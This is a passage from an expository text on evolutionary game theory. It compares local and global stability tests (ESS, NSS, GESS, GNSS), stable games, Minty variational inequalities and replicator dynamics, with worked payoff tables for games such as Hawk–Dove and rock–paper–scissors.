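Every GNSS is a symmetric equilibrium strategy. If x is a GNSS, its lead over any mutant m is at least zero at every positive mutant share ε. That lead is (1 − ε)g + εh and approaches g as ε shrinks to zero. So g cannot be negative, which is the Nash condition.

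A GESS x is the only symmetric equilibrium strategy in its game. Every other strategy y satisfies x·Ay > y·Ay, so a player in a population of y-players could gain by switching to x, which means y is not a best reply to itself. The game may still have asymmetric equilibria, as Hawk–Dove does.

The GNSSs of a game form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two of them is also a GNSS. Two GNSSs each earn at least the average payoff in every population, so any mixture of them does too, because its payoff lies between theirs. Equilibrium strategies do not always form a convex set. In the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, both pure strategies are equilibria, but only one mixture of them is.

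### Stable games

Some games guarantee that every symmetric equilibrium strategy passes the weak global test. Hofbauer and Sandholm call a game stable if

z·Az ≤ 0

for every change z in population shares, where the entries of z sum to zero because one strategy's gain in share is another's loss. If z is the difference between a mutant m and a resident x, multiplying out gives

z·Az = g − h.

So a game is stable when h is at least as large as g for every pair of strategies, which means a resident's payoff advantage over a mutant never shrinks as the mutant spreads.

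The theorem follows directly. At an equilibrium, g is at least zero, and in a stable game, h is at least g. So h is at least zero for every mutant, and the equilibrium strategy is a GNSS. Since every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium, every stable game has a GNSS. If z·Az is negative for every nonzero change z, the game is strictly stable. Then h is greater than g, and the equilibrium strategy is a GESS.

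Hofbauer and Sandholm describe the condition as "self-defeating externalities". When players switch from one strategy to another, the payoff to the strategy they adopt falls or stays the same relative to the payoff to the one they left. In Hawk–Dove, if a tenth of the population switches from Dove to Hawk, the payoff to Hawk falls by 0.3 and the payoff to Dove by only 0.1. In the coordination game, by contrast, each player who joins the first convention makes it more attractive to the next player.

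A game with two pure strategies is stable if they earn at least as much in total against each other as against themselves. These totals are 2 and 0 in Hawk–Dove, which is stable, and 0 and 3 in the coordination game, which is not. With three strategies, checking each pair is not enough. Every pair in the game of Lock, Key and Neither passes, but moving players from Neither to Lock and Key in equal numbers makes both more attractive, so the game is not stable. It therefore has an equilibrium that is not a GNSS, in which everyone plays Neither. Nobody gains by switching alone, but once some players have switched to Lock and some to Key, they do better than those who still play Neither.

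A game can also have a GESS without being stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defector's lead over a cooperator falls from 2 when everyone defects to 1 when everyone cooperates, but it never disappears. Stability of the game is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for its equilibrium strategies to pass the weak test. It is a convenient condition because it can be checked without first finding an equilibrium.

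A strictly stable game also stays strictly stable if its payoffs change slightly, so small errors in a biologist's payoff estimates won't create a second equilibrium.

### The direction of payoffs

The inequality behind the global tests also has a geometric meaning. With three pure strategies, the population states form a triangle whose corners are the pure strategies. The payoffs Ay at a state y then define a direction. To find it, we subtract the unweighted average of the three payoffs from each payoff and change each strategy's share in proportion to the difference. The shares still add up to one, and strategies with above-average payoffs gain at the expense of those with below-average payoffs.

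Suppose that the step has length proportional to a small number t. The squared distance to x changes by

2t(y − x)·Ay,

plus a term in t² that becomes negligible for small enough steps. If x is a GESS, (y − x)·Ay is negative for every other y, so a small enough step from any state inside the triangle ends closer to x. If x is a GNSS, the payoffs may also point at a right angle to the direction of x, but never away from it.

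An ESS has this property only in its own neighbourhood. Further out, payoffs may favour movement towards another equilibrium. Real populations need not follow the payoffs exactly, so whether they reach x depends on how their members change strategy, which a later section covers.

### Minty's inequality

Mathematicians arrived at the weak global test through variational inequalities, a type of problem that arises in physics, engineering and economics. In these problems, a rule F assigns a direction F(x) to every point x of a convex set, and the task is to find a point that satisfies an inequality involving F. *On the generalization of a direct method of the calculus of variations* (Minty, 1967) introduced the general form of the test in the same year that Hamilton published his sex-ratio work.

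Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition*, distinguish two versions of the problem. In the version named after Guido Stampacchia, the solution x satisfies

F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y.

In Minty's version, F is evaluated at the alternative instead:

F(y)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y.

If F(x) = −Ax, Stampacchia's inequality becomes the Nash condition, x·Ax ≥ y·Ax, and Minty's becomes the GNSS condition, x·Ay ≥ y·Ay. The other results translate in the same way.

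| Variational inequalities | Symmetric games |
|---|---|
| Stampacchia solution | Symmetric equilibrium strategy |
| Minty solution | GNSS |
| Minty's lemma: for a continuous F, every Minty solution is a Stampacchia solution | Every GNSS is an equilibrium strategy |
| Monotone F, for which both problems have the same solutions | Stable game |

If F is continuous and the set is closed and bounded, Stampacchia's problem always has a solution, but Minty's may not. The coordination game, for example, has three equilibria but no GNSS.

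Anagnostides and colleagues also point out that the two problems have the same solutions under pseudomonotonicity, a weaker condition than monotonicity. In games, this means that if strategy x does at least as well as strategy y when everyone plays x, then x also does at least as well as y when everyone plays y. Every Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies this condition, including the one above that is not stable, because whichever strategy defects more often does better against any opponent.

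The inequality also proved useful to traffic engineers. Drivers want short journeys, but a route usually gets slower as more drivers choose it. Traffic is in equilibrium when no driver can shorten their journey by changing route. Early models assumed that drivers on different routes delay each other symmetrically. But where a side road gives way to a main road, main-road traffic may delay side-road traffic far more than the reverse. In *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria*, Smith (1979) developed a theory for such junctions, with conditions under which an equilibrium exists, is unique and is stable. Avramopoulos notes that under mild assumptions a traffic equilibrium is a GESS.

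Hofbauer and Sandholm trace the strict test in evolutionary game theory back to Hamilton, then to a 1983 paper by Pohley and Thomas and to Joosten's *Deterministic evolutionary dynamics* (1996). Joosten assumed only that fitness varies continuously with the make-up of the population, which allows for cases where animals do not meet in pairs. The global inequality still applies in those cases because it requires only the payoffs in each population y, while the two-part form of the ESS depends on pairwise meetings.

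### Rock–paper–scissors

In rock–paper–scissors, the relative size of wins and losses determines which tests the equilibrium passes. Let the payoff be w for a win, −l for a loss and 0 for a draw, with w and l positive.

| Payoff to the row player | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −l | w |
| Paper | w | 0 | −l |
| Scissors | −l | w | 0 |

The only symmetric equilibrium strategy, x, plays each move a third of the time. Against any population y, it wins a third of its meetings and loses a third, so it earns (w − l)/3.

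What the population itself earns depends on how often its members draw. Every meeting that is not a draw gives the two players w − l in total, or (w − l)/2 each on average. If the shares of the three moves are y₁, y₂ and y₃, the chance of a draw is y₁² + y₂² + y₃². This is lowest, at one third, when the shares are equal, and it exceeds one third by exactly |x − y|², the squared distance between the population and the equal mixture. The population therefore misses out on that many extra decisive meetings, compared with an x-player, and the advantage of x is

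x·Ay − y·Ay = ((w − l)/2)|x − y|².

| Population | Chance of a draw | Advantage of x if w = 2, l = 1 | if w = 1, l = 1 | if w = 1, l = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half Rock, a quarter each of the others | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0 | −0.021 |
| Half Rock, half Paper | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0 | −0.083 |
| All Rock | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | −0.333 |

If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, players gain on average from a decisive meeting. The equal mixture has more decisive meetings than any other population has among its own members, so it is a GESS. Hofbauer and Sandholm call the game with these payoffs the good version.

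In the standard version, where w = l, the advantage is zero everywhere, so the equal mixture is a GNSS but not an ESS. At any other state, the payoff vector is perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium and favours movement around it. The game also shows that a unique GNSS need not be a GESS.

In the bad version, a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, as in the earlier example with payoffs of 1 and −2. The equal mixture then does worse than every mutant at every positive mutant share, so it is not even an NSS.

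### Zero-sum games

In a symmetric zero-sum game such as standard rock–paper–scissors, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so any strategy earns zero on average against itself. The resident x therefore leads the mutant m by −m·Ax in meetings with residents and by x·Am in meetings with mutants. These leads are equal because x gains from m exactly what m loses to x. The resident's lead is therefore the same at every frequency, so z·Az is always zero. Hofbauer and Sandholm call games with this property null stable.

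A strategy's invasion barrier against a mutant is therefore either 1 or non-existent, so local and global tests give the same answer. A GNSS is a strategy that never loses on average to any opponent, which is also the cautious player's choice in the classical theory of zero-sum games. Von Neumann proved that such a strategy always exists. A GESS exists only if one pure strategy beats every other. A mixed strategy can't be a GESS here, because at equilibrium it ties with each of the pure strategies it mixes, at every frequency.

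Contests between two separate populations, such as predators and prey, are also null stable if they are stable at all. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's proof, members of each population meet only members of the other, so every term in z·Az multiplies a change in one population by a change in the other. Reversing one change and keeping the other turns z·Az into its negative. Neither value can be positive in a stable game, so both are zero. A strictly stable game therefore needs some competition within a population.

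### Waiting contests with finitely many limits

A finite version of Maynard Smith's waiting contest has n possible waiting times, with costs c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ. As before, the animal that chooses the longer time wins the prize, and both bear the cost of the shorter time. If they choose the same time, they share the prize.

Hofbauer and Sandholm's *Online Appendix to "Stable Games and their Dynamics"* (2009) proves that this game is stable for any prize. Let Zₖ be the total change in the share of animals prepared to wait at least until time k. Then

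z·Az = −[(c₂ − c₁)Z₂² + (c₃ − c₂)Z₃² + … + (cₙ − cₙ₋₁)Zₙ²].

Each term is a rise in cost multiplied by a square, so the total is never positive. The formula is the finite version of the earlier integral for the continuous contest, and the prize cancels for the same reason. If each waiting time costs more than the one before, the total is zero only when z is zero, so the game is strictly stable and its equilibrium strategy is a GESS.

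For example, let the prize be 2 and the costs 0, 1 and 2.

| Payoff to the row player | against short wait | against medium wait | against long wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium wait | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Long wait | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The equilibrium strategy chooses the short wait half the time and the long wait half the time. All three pure strategies earn ½ against it. In a population where a share s₂ is prepared to wait at least a medium time and a share s₃ a long time, its advantage over the average is

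(½ − s₂)² + (½ − s₃)².

This is zero only at the equilibrium, where s₂ and s₃ are both ½. If everyone chooses the medium wait, residents earn 0, while a lone player of the equilibrium mixture earns ½. Imhof derives an explicit formula for the ESS of a waiting contest with a finite list of times.

### Games with several conventions

The main objection to the global tests is that they reject conventions that are plainly stable. Where everyone drives on the right, a lone driver who switches to the left does badly, and the same is true with the sides reversed. Yet neither convention is a GESS, or even a GNSS, because each does badly when everyone else drives on the other side.

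Changing the payoffs cannot make both conventions pass while both remain strict equilibria. If players can follow either x or y, x's barrier against y is the share of y-players at which the two strategies earn the same, and y's barrier against x is the remaining share. The two barriers therefore add up to 1, as 2/3 and 1/3 did in the coordination game. If one convention had a barrier of 1, the other would have a barrier of 0 and would not be a strict equilibrium.

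A defender can reply that the global tests are meant to pick out games in which a population's history does not decide which strategy has the advantage. If a game has a GESS, a theorist who knows nothing about the population's past can name the only strategy that wins from any starting mix. But nobody can predict from the payoffs alone which of two conventions a country will follow, so a test should not select either one.

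The reply is convincing as long as we don't take failing the global test to mean that a convention will collapse. A convention with an invasion barrier of 1/3 may last for centuries if no shock ever shifts a third of the population to another strategy. A conservation biologist planning to release a known number of animals would find the size of the barrier more useful than either a local or a global test.

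Milchtaich's standard of global stability lies between the two. A strategy is globally stable if a player who switches from it to any alternative loses on average, when every possible number of others playing the alternative is equally likely. With two players, this means g + h must be positive for every alternative, so the resident's lead must be positive when the alternative makes up half the population. At most one strategy can meet this standard, since two strategies can't each beat the other in the same evenly split population.

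In the coordination game, only the convention with payoff 2 passes. Milchtaich shows that when a game has two pure strategies and both are equilibria, the risk-dominant one passes. This standard therefore selects a convention where the GESS test selects none. But it treats a half-and-half population as the decisive case, and nothing would lead a population that already follows the other convention to that state.

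### Infinitely many strategies

When a strategy can be any number in an interval, such as a waiting time or a body size, the result of a local test can depend on which populations count as close to the resident one. Milchtaich's game on an interval is an example. Global tests don't require a definition of closeness because they cover every population.

Anderson and colleagues define the GNSS and GESS for populations described by a probability distribution over a continuum of strategies. The inequalities are the same as before, with integrals replacing sums. A stable game, which they call monotone, is again one where a strategy never becomes relatively more attractive as players switch to it.

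*Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (2026) gives an example from epidemics. People choose how to distance themselves, and each strategy is a number between zero and a fixed limit. A person's costs depend on their own choice and on the behavior of the rest of the population, which determines how far the infection spreads. The paper proves that one choice x* costs strictly less than any other choice y, both when everyone else chooses x* and when everyone else chooses y. The second inequality is the GESS condition, written for costs instead of payoffs and applied to populations in which everyone makes the same choice.

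The paper concludes that x* is an ESS, although it proves that x* is superior far outside any neighbourhood. In a pairwise game, a resident that does better than a mutant when the mutant is very rare and when it is very common also does better at every frequency in between. Costs in this model are not linear in the mutant's frequency, so the two inequalities leave open what happens when some people choose x* and others choose y. A full global result would need a separate argument for those mixed populations.

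Games with infinitely many strategies can also behave differently from their finite approximations. Anderson and colleagues construct a waiting contest with a continuum of waiting times in which the population does not converge to an equilibrium, although it does in the finite versions. A tiny increase in the time an animal is willing to wait can turn a loss into a win, so its payoff jumps. They then propose a variant with continuous payoffs and prove that it is stable.

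## Where the four tests agree and where they differ

With finitely many pure strategies, all four tests depend on x·Ay − y·Ay, the payoff advantage of the resident strategy x over the average member of a population y. This advantage is zero when y = x. The tests differ in how far from x the advantage must be nonnegative, and in whether it may be zero at other points in that range.

### Six possible results

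Three implications follow from the definitions:

- Every GESS is both an ESS and a GNSS.
- Every ESS and every GNSS is an NSS.
- Every NSS is a symmetric Nash equilibrium strategy.

The first two hold because the whole strategy space includes every neighbourhood of x, and because a strict inequality implies the weak one. The third follows from the argument given earlier for a GNSS, which involves only rare mutants. Anderson and colleagues prove the same implications for games with infinitely many strategies, but there the third also requires the assumption that the lead does not jump when the mutants' share reaches zero.

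Four tests with two outcomes each would allow sixteen combinations. The implications leave six, and all six occur.

| Tests passed | Example |
|---|---|
| All four | Half Hawk in Hawk–Dove |
| ESS, GNSS, NSS | The first strategy when the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0) |
| ESS, NSS | Either convention in the coordination game |
| GNSS, NSS | Any strategy when all payoffs are equal |
| NSS | The first strategy when the rows are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2) |
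| None | Pure Hawk in Hawk–Dove |

ESS and GNSS do not imply each other. A convention in the coordination game is an ESS, but it does worse than the other convention once enough players have switched, so it is not a GNSS. Weibull's simplest example of a game without an ESS is one in which all payoffs are equal. Every strategy in that game ties with every other at every frequency, so every strategy is a GNSS.

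### Games with two pure strategies

For a pure strategy in a game with two strategies, four payoffs decide all the tests.

| Payoff to the row player | against first | against second |
|---|---|---|
| First | a | b |
| Second | c | d |

Suppose a share p of the population plays the second strategy and the rest play the first. The first strategy's lead over the population average is

p[(1 − p)(a − c) + p(b − d)].

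The bracket is what the first strategy earns minus what the second earns. As p rises from 0 to 1, it moves in a straight line from a − c to b − d. The first strategy therefore passes each test under these conditions:

- ESS: a > c, or a = c and b > d.
- NSS: a > c, or a = c and b ≥ d.
- GESS: a ≥ c and b > d.
- GNSS: a ≥ c and b ≥ d.

For the local tests, b and d matter only when a = c, because the bracket is close to a − c when p is small. The global tests depend on the bracket at both p = 0 and p = 1. The GESS condition requires b > d but only a ≥ c, because the population at p = 1 differs from x, so a tie there counts as a failure, while the population at p = 0 is x itself.

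| a compared with c | b compared with d | ESS | NSS | GESS | GNSS | Example rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greater | greater | yes | yes | yes | yes | (2, 5), (0, 4) |
| greater | equal | yes | yes | no | yes | (1, 0), (0, 0) |
| greater | less | yes | yes | no | no | (2, 0), (0, 1) |
| equal | greater | yes | yes | yes | yes | (1, 1), (1, 0) |
| equal | equal | no | yes | no | yes | (1, 1), (1, 1) |
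| equal | less | no | no | no | no | (1, 1), (1, 2) |
| less | any | no | no | no | no | (0, 0), (1, 0) |

If no two payoffs in a column are equal, the strict and weak tests give the same answer, and only the choice between a local and a global test matters. Payoffs estimated from field data are rarely exactly equal, except between strategies that produce the same behaviour, such as Mouse and Retaliator.

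### Ties at the far edge

In the game with payoff rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), two players each earn 1 if both choose the first strategy and nothing otherwise. The first strategy's lead is p(1 − p). It is positive whenever both strategies are present and falls to zero when everyone plays the second, because a lone player of the first strategy would then earn nothing, like everyone else. So the first strategy is an ESS and a GNSS, but not a GESS.

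When a strategy x is both an ESS and a GNSS, a tie can occur only at the edge of the strategy space. To see why, follow a straight line from x through any other population until it reaches the edge, at a point m. A fraction ε of the way along, x's lead over the population average is

ε[(1 − ε)g + εh],

where g and h are x's leads over m in meetings with residents and with mutants. The bracket is positive for small ε because x is an ESS, and it is never negative because x is a GNSS. If it reached zero before ε = 1, it would be negative beyond that point, since it changes in a straight line. So it can be zero only at m itself.

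At m, at least one of the pure strategies that x uses is absent, because otherwise the line could continue past m. So x strictly beats the average of every other population that contains all of x's pure strategies. The mixture of Lock and Key ties with a population of Neither, which is consistent with this rule because that population contains no Lock or Key.

An ESS that is also a GNSS is the only GNSS in its game. If there were a second, every mixture of the two would also be a GNSS, and therefore an equilibrium strategy, including mixtures arbitrarily close to the ESS. But Avramopoulos notes in *On the computational complexity of evolution* (2018) that an ESS is isolated, meaning that no other symmetric equilibrium strategies are close to it. This holds for the same reason that a game with a GESS has no other symmetric equilibrium strategies.

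In the game with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), everyone playing the second strategy is also an equilibrium, so the game has no GESS, which must be the only symmetric equilibrium strategy. But a strategy can meet that condition without being a GESS, as an example with a third strategy shows.

| Payoff to the row player | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
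| Strategy 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the three strategies have shares y₁, y₂ and y₃, strategy 1 leads the population average by

y₁(1 − y₁) + y₃².

This is never negative, and it is zero only when everyone plays strategy 1 or everyone plays strategy 2. Everyone playing strategy 2 is no longer an equilibrium, because strategy 3 earns 1 there. Strategy 1 is now the only symmetric equilibrium strategy. It is an ESS and a GNSS, but not a GESS, because it still ties with a population of strategy 2. Strategy 3 would do better than strategy 2 in that population, but the GESS test compares the population only with strategy 1.

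### Equalizers

The local and global tests agree for an equalizer, a strategy against which all strategies earn the same payoff. An equalizer is an ESS exactly when it is a GESS, and an NSS exactly when it is a GNSS. Avramopoulos and Ghost of Helags derive this from the two-part definition. Every mutant y ties with an equalizer x under the first condition, so the tie-break must hold for every mutant. The tie-break is x·Ay > y·Ay for an ESS and x·Ay ≥ y·Ay for an NSS, and requiring it for every mutant is the same as the global test.

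A second proof explains why distance does not matter. Since x and y earn the same against x, the product (x − y)·Ax is zero, and subtracting it changes nothing:

x·Ay − y·Ay = (x − y)·Ay − (x − y)·Ax = −(x − y)·A(x − y).

The difference x − y appears twice on the right, so doubling y's distance from x in the same direction quadruples the lead and keeps its sign. In Hawk–Dove, for example, half Hawk leads by 0.125 when the Hawk share is a quarter and by 0.5 when there are no Hawks. Every straight line out of x starts inside any neighbourhood of x, however small, so the signs there determine the signs everywhere.

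If x is not an equalizer, the lead has two parts:

(x − y)·Ax − (x − y)·A(x − y).

The first part grows in proportion to the distance from x, and the second in proportion to its square. Close to x the first part dominates unless it is zero, but further away the second can outweigh it. In the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, the convention that pays 2 has a lead of 2p − 3p² when a share p follows the other convention. The term 2p keeps the lead positive when p is small, and the term −3p² brings it down to zero at p = 2/3.

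An interior equilibrium strategy uses every pure strategy, and all of them must earn the same against it, so it is an equalizer. Weibull therefore describes an interior ESS as having a form of "global superiority". A pure strategy can also be an equalizer, as in one of Weibull's examples. Two players are invited to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and either can veto it by abstaining, which gives both 2. With a payoff of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and with the two equivalent ways of abstaining merged into one, the game is as follows.

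| Payoff to the row player | against Abstain | against Cooperate | against Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Declining the invitation looks sensible, but Abstain is not even an NSS. Cooperators earn 2 against abstainers, as everyone does, and 4 against each other. If cooperators make up a share c of the population and defectors a share d, the lead of Abstain is

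d² − cd − 2c² = (d + c)(d − 2c).

Abstain does better than the population average exactly when there are more than twice as many defectors as cooperators, whatever share of the population accepts the invitation.

### What an interior equilibrium reveals about the game

From an interior strategy, a population can move in every direction because the share of any pure strategy can rise or fall. A local test at an interior equilibrium x therefore determines the sign of z·Az for every change z in population shares. Hofbauer and Sandholm use this to show that a game with an interior ESS is strictly stable and a game with an interior NSS is stable. It follows that every symmetric equilibrium strategy in a game with an interior NSS is a GNSS.

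So an interior equilibrium strategy passes all four tests, only the two weak ones, or none, which makes three possible results instead of six. The good, standard and bad versions of rock–paper–scissors illustrate these cases, in that order.

An equalizer at the edge reveals less, because the population can move away from it only in some directions. Suppose that players who accept the invitation play a coordination game in place of the Prisoner's Dilemma, earning 1 each if they choose the same convention and nothing if they don't. Abstaining still gives both players 2. If shares y₂ and y₃ of the population follow the two conventions, the lead of Abstain is

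2(y₂ + y₃)² − y₂² − y₃²,

which is positive unless everyone abstains. Abstain is therefore a GESS. But the game is not stable, since each convention becomes more attractive relative to the other as players switch to it.

For a game with a single interior equilibrium, *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026) turns the ESS test into a calculation with one matrix. Let n be the last pure strategy, and for every pair of the others let

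bᵢⱼ = aᵢₙ + aₙᵢ + aⱼₙ + aₙⱼ − aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ − 2aₙₙ.

The equilibrium is an ESS exactly when the matrix B is positive definite, meaning v·Bv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. This is because v·Bv = −2z·Az, where z is the change in shares whose first n − 1 entries are those of v and whose last entry keeps the total share at one. For an NSS, v·Bv need only be nonnegative.

Each diagonal entry bᵢᵢ of B is twice the amount by which strategies i and n earn more in total against each other than when each plays itself. If any of these entries is negative, the equilibrium fails all four tests. In Haigh's three-strategy game, strategies 1 and 3 earn 5 + 1 = 6 against each other and 4 + 3 = 7 when each plays itself, so b₁₁ is −2. We can therefore rule out the interior equilibrium without calculating its probabilities.

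### Passing only the NSS test

A strategy can pass the NSS test and fail the other three only if the game has at least three pure strategies. In a game with two, a pure strategy is an NSS but not an ESS only if a = c and b = d, and it is then a GNSS. A mixed NSS in such a game is interior, so it is also a GNSS.

With three strategies, the first strategy in this game is an example.

| Payoff to the row player | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
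|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Its lead depends only on the share y₃ that plays strategy 3:

(1 − y₃) − [(1 − y₃)² + 2y₃²] = y₃(1 − 3y₃).

The lead is zero when only strategies 1 and 2 are present, so strategy 1 is not an ESS. It is positive when y₃ is between 0 and 1/3, so strategy 1 is an NSS. It is negative when y₃ is above 1/3, so strategy 1 is not a GNSS.

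Strategies 1 and 2 are copies of each other. If we merge them, the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the merged strategy is an ESS. This is why *Evolutionary stability and payoff equivalence in an Eisert-Wilkens-Lewenstein quantum game* distinguishes a game that contains copies from the version in which they are merged. Copies cannot affect the weak tests, because payoffs depend only on the copies' combined share. They affect the strict tests only when the resident uses one of the copied strategies. For example, adding a copy of strategy 3 would not change strategy 1's results.

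Merging two strategies does not always help. In Maynard Smith and Price's table, Retaliator also passes only the NSS test. It ties with Mouse but is not a copy of it, so a biologist cannot treat the two as one.

### Games with shared payoffs

A game is doubly symmetric if the two players always receive the same payoff, so that aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ, as in the coordination game. Avramopoulos notes that x is an ESS of such a game exactly when it is a strict local maximum of the average payoff x·Ax. A strict global maximum, however, need not be a GESS. In the coordination game, the average payoff is highest, at 2, when everyone follows the first convention, but that convention is not even a GNSS.

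A global maximum of the average payoff corresponds to a weaker requirement. Since x earns as much against m as m earns against x, those two payoffs cancel when we add the leads g and h:

g + h = x·Ax − m·Am.

So x gives the highest possible average payoff exactly when g + h is at least zero for every mutant, that is, when x does at least as well as any mutant that makes up half the population. This condition is the weak form of Milchtaich's standard of global stability. A GNSS must also do at least as well as the mutants when they make up nearly the whole population, which requires h itself to be at least zero.

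In doubly symmetric games, every GNSS therefore maximises the average payoff. Every strategy that maximises it is an NSS, because the resident earns at least as much as any mutant whose share is at most one half. Such a strategy always exists, so every doubly symmetric game has an NSS.

### Existence, number and shape

Other games may have no NSS even when they have several equilibria, as this example from Weibull's lectures shows.

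| Payoff to the row player | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The game has four symmetric equilibrium strategies, the three pure strategies and the equal mixture, and none of them is an NSS. Strategy 3 ties with strategy 1 in a population of strategy 1, but earns 1 against itself, while strategy 1 earns 0 against it. Strategy 2 fails against strategy 1 in the same way, and strategy 3 fails against strategy 2. The equal mixture earns 2/3 against any pure strategy, while that pure strategy earns 1 against itself.

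This game is a borderline case. If each strategy earned slightly more against itself, all three pure strategies would be ESSs. If each earned slightly less, no pure strategy would be an equilibrium and there would still be no NSS. In Haigh's game, by contrast, every candidate fails by a clear margin, so small changes to the payoffs cannot create an NSS. *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* proves a related result for interior ESSs. For two, three and four pure strategies, there are classes of games with no interior ESS, and any small enough change to a game's payoffs leaves it in its class.

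The tests also differ in how many strategies can pass and how those strategies are arranged. ESSs are isolated and finite in number. NSSs can form lines or larger regions. In the game with two copied strategies, for example, the NSSs are all the mixtures of strategies 1 and 2, plus strategy 3 by itself. Such a line may also lack an end point, as do the mixtures of Retaliator with under 7 per cent Mouse. The mixture at the exact limit is not an NSS, because any further rise in Mice gives Prober-Retaliators an advantage.

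The GNSSs form a convex set, so a game with two of them has infinitely many. The set includes its boundary points, because a weak inequality that holds for every strategy in a convergent sequence also holds for the limit.

| | Does every game have one? | How many can there be? | Shape of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium strategy | yes | from one to infinitely many | closed, possibly in several pieces |
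| NSS | no | from none to infinitely many | possibly in several pieces, and may lack end points |
| ESS | no | finitely many, possibly none | isolated points, with no support inside another |
| GNSS | no | none, one or infinitely many | closed and convex |
| GESS | no | at most one | a single point, and the only symmetric equilibrium strategy |

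## Does passing a test predict where a population goes?

The four tests compare payoffs but include no rule for how a population changes. When there is only one type of mutant among the residents, the outcome is the same under any rule that increases the share of the type with the higher payoff. With three or more strategies, the outcome can depend on the rule, and theorists disagree about how much a payoff test can then predict.

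### The dispute

In *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, Huttegger and Zollman (2010) describe a common method in biology, which is to model a situation as a game, find its ESSs and treat them as the possible outcomes of evolution. Few biologists have defended this method explicitly, but Huttegger and Zollman find it implicit in much of the literature. They object that the ESS test considers only small disturbances from an equilibrium, so it cannot show how a population would get there from far away. A population may also settle at a state that is not an ESS. *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* (2013) likewise argues that such tests show only that a population resists invasion, not that evolution is likely to produce it.

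Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, introduced the replicator dynamic and used it to find a stable state that is not an ESS. They still expected biologists to go on using the ESS because it is easy to work with and needs no assumption about how payoffs turn into growth. Many of the games in the literature also had only two pure strategies, and in such games the ESS test and dynamic stability agree. Finally, the games that had been studied seemed to have enough ESSs to account for what biologists observed.

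That last argument is weak, because biologists who look only for ESSs are unlikely to notice anything else. Huttegger and Zollman suspect that this is why the literature contains so few examples of other stable mixtures.

### Relative entropy under the replicator dynamic

Suppose that every animal plays one pure strategy all its life, its offspring copy it, and payoffs are growth rates. The share yᵢ of strategy i then changes at the rate

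yᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − y·Ay],

which is the replicator dynamic. In Hawk–Dove, the Hawk share p changes at the rate p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so it rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. A population of pure Doves therefore remains one, although a single Hawk would do well there.

A state is Lyapunov stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays as close as we like. It is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and every population that starts close enough converges to it.

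To find out which states are stable, we need a measure of how far the population y is from the strategy x. A suitable one is the relative entropy of x from y,

H(y) = Σᵢ xᵢ log(xᵢ/yᵢ),

where the sum covers the pure strategies that x uses. It is zero when y = x and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the population lacks one of x's pure strategies, and if it is small, y must be close to x.

Only the shares yᵢ change over time. The replicator dynamic makes log yᵢ grow at the rate (Ay)ᵢ − y·Ay, so H changes at the rate

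−Σᵢ xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − y·Ay] = −(x·Ay − y·Ay) = −(x − y)·Ay.

The middle expression is minus x's payoff lead over the population average, and all four tests use that lead. For example, the relative entropy of half Hawk from a population with a quarter Hawks is 0.144. Half Hawk's payoff exceeds that population's average by 0.125, so the relative entropy falls at that rate.

Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund wrote this proof using the product of the terms yᵢ raised to the powers xᵢ, which rises as H falls. The proof covers every ESS. Taylor and Jonker's original theorem required the ESS to be regular, meaning that any pure strategy it does not use earns strictly less against it than the ESS earns against itself.

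### What each test implies

If x is an ESS, its lead is positive at every other state in some neighbourhood of x. If a population starts close enough to x, its relative entropy therefore keeps falling and it converges to x, so every ESS is asymptotically stable.

If x is an NSS, its lead near x may be zero but not negative. Relative entropy therefore cannot rise there, so a population that starts close to x stays close but need not return to x. For example, if a few Mice and Prober-Retaliators enter a population of Retaliators, the Prober-Retaliators die out, but some Mice remain because selection no longer acts against them.

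If x is a GESS, relative entropy falls from every state where it is finite, so x attracts every population that contains all of x's pure strategies. The same is true of a strategy that is both an ESS and a GNSS, because it can tie only with populations that lack one of its pure strategies, and relative entropy is infinite for those populations. Under the replicator dynamic, passing the stricter GESS test therefore adds nothing to the prediction. For example, with payoff rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), the first strategy is not a GESS, but it takes over from any positive share.

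If x is a GNSS, relative entropy H never rises, wherever the population starts. The population can't lose any of x's pure strategies, but it may circle x forever. In standard rock–paper–scissors, the equal mixture earns the same payoff against any population as that population earns on average against itself, so H is constant and the population moves round a closed curve. When Rock is common, Paper spreads, then Scissors, then Rock again.

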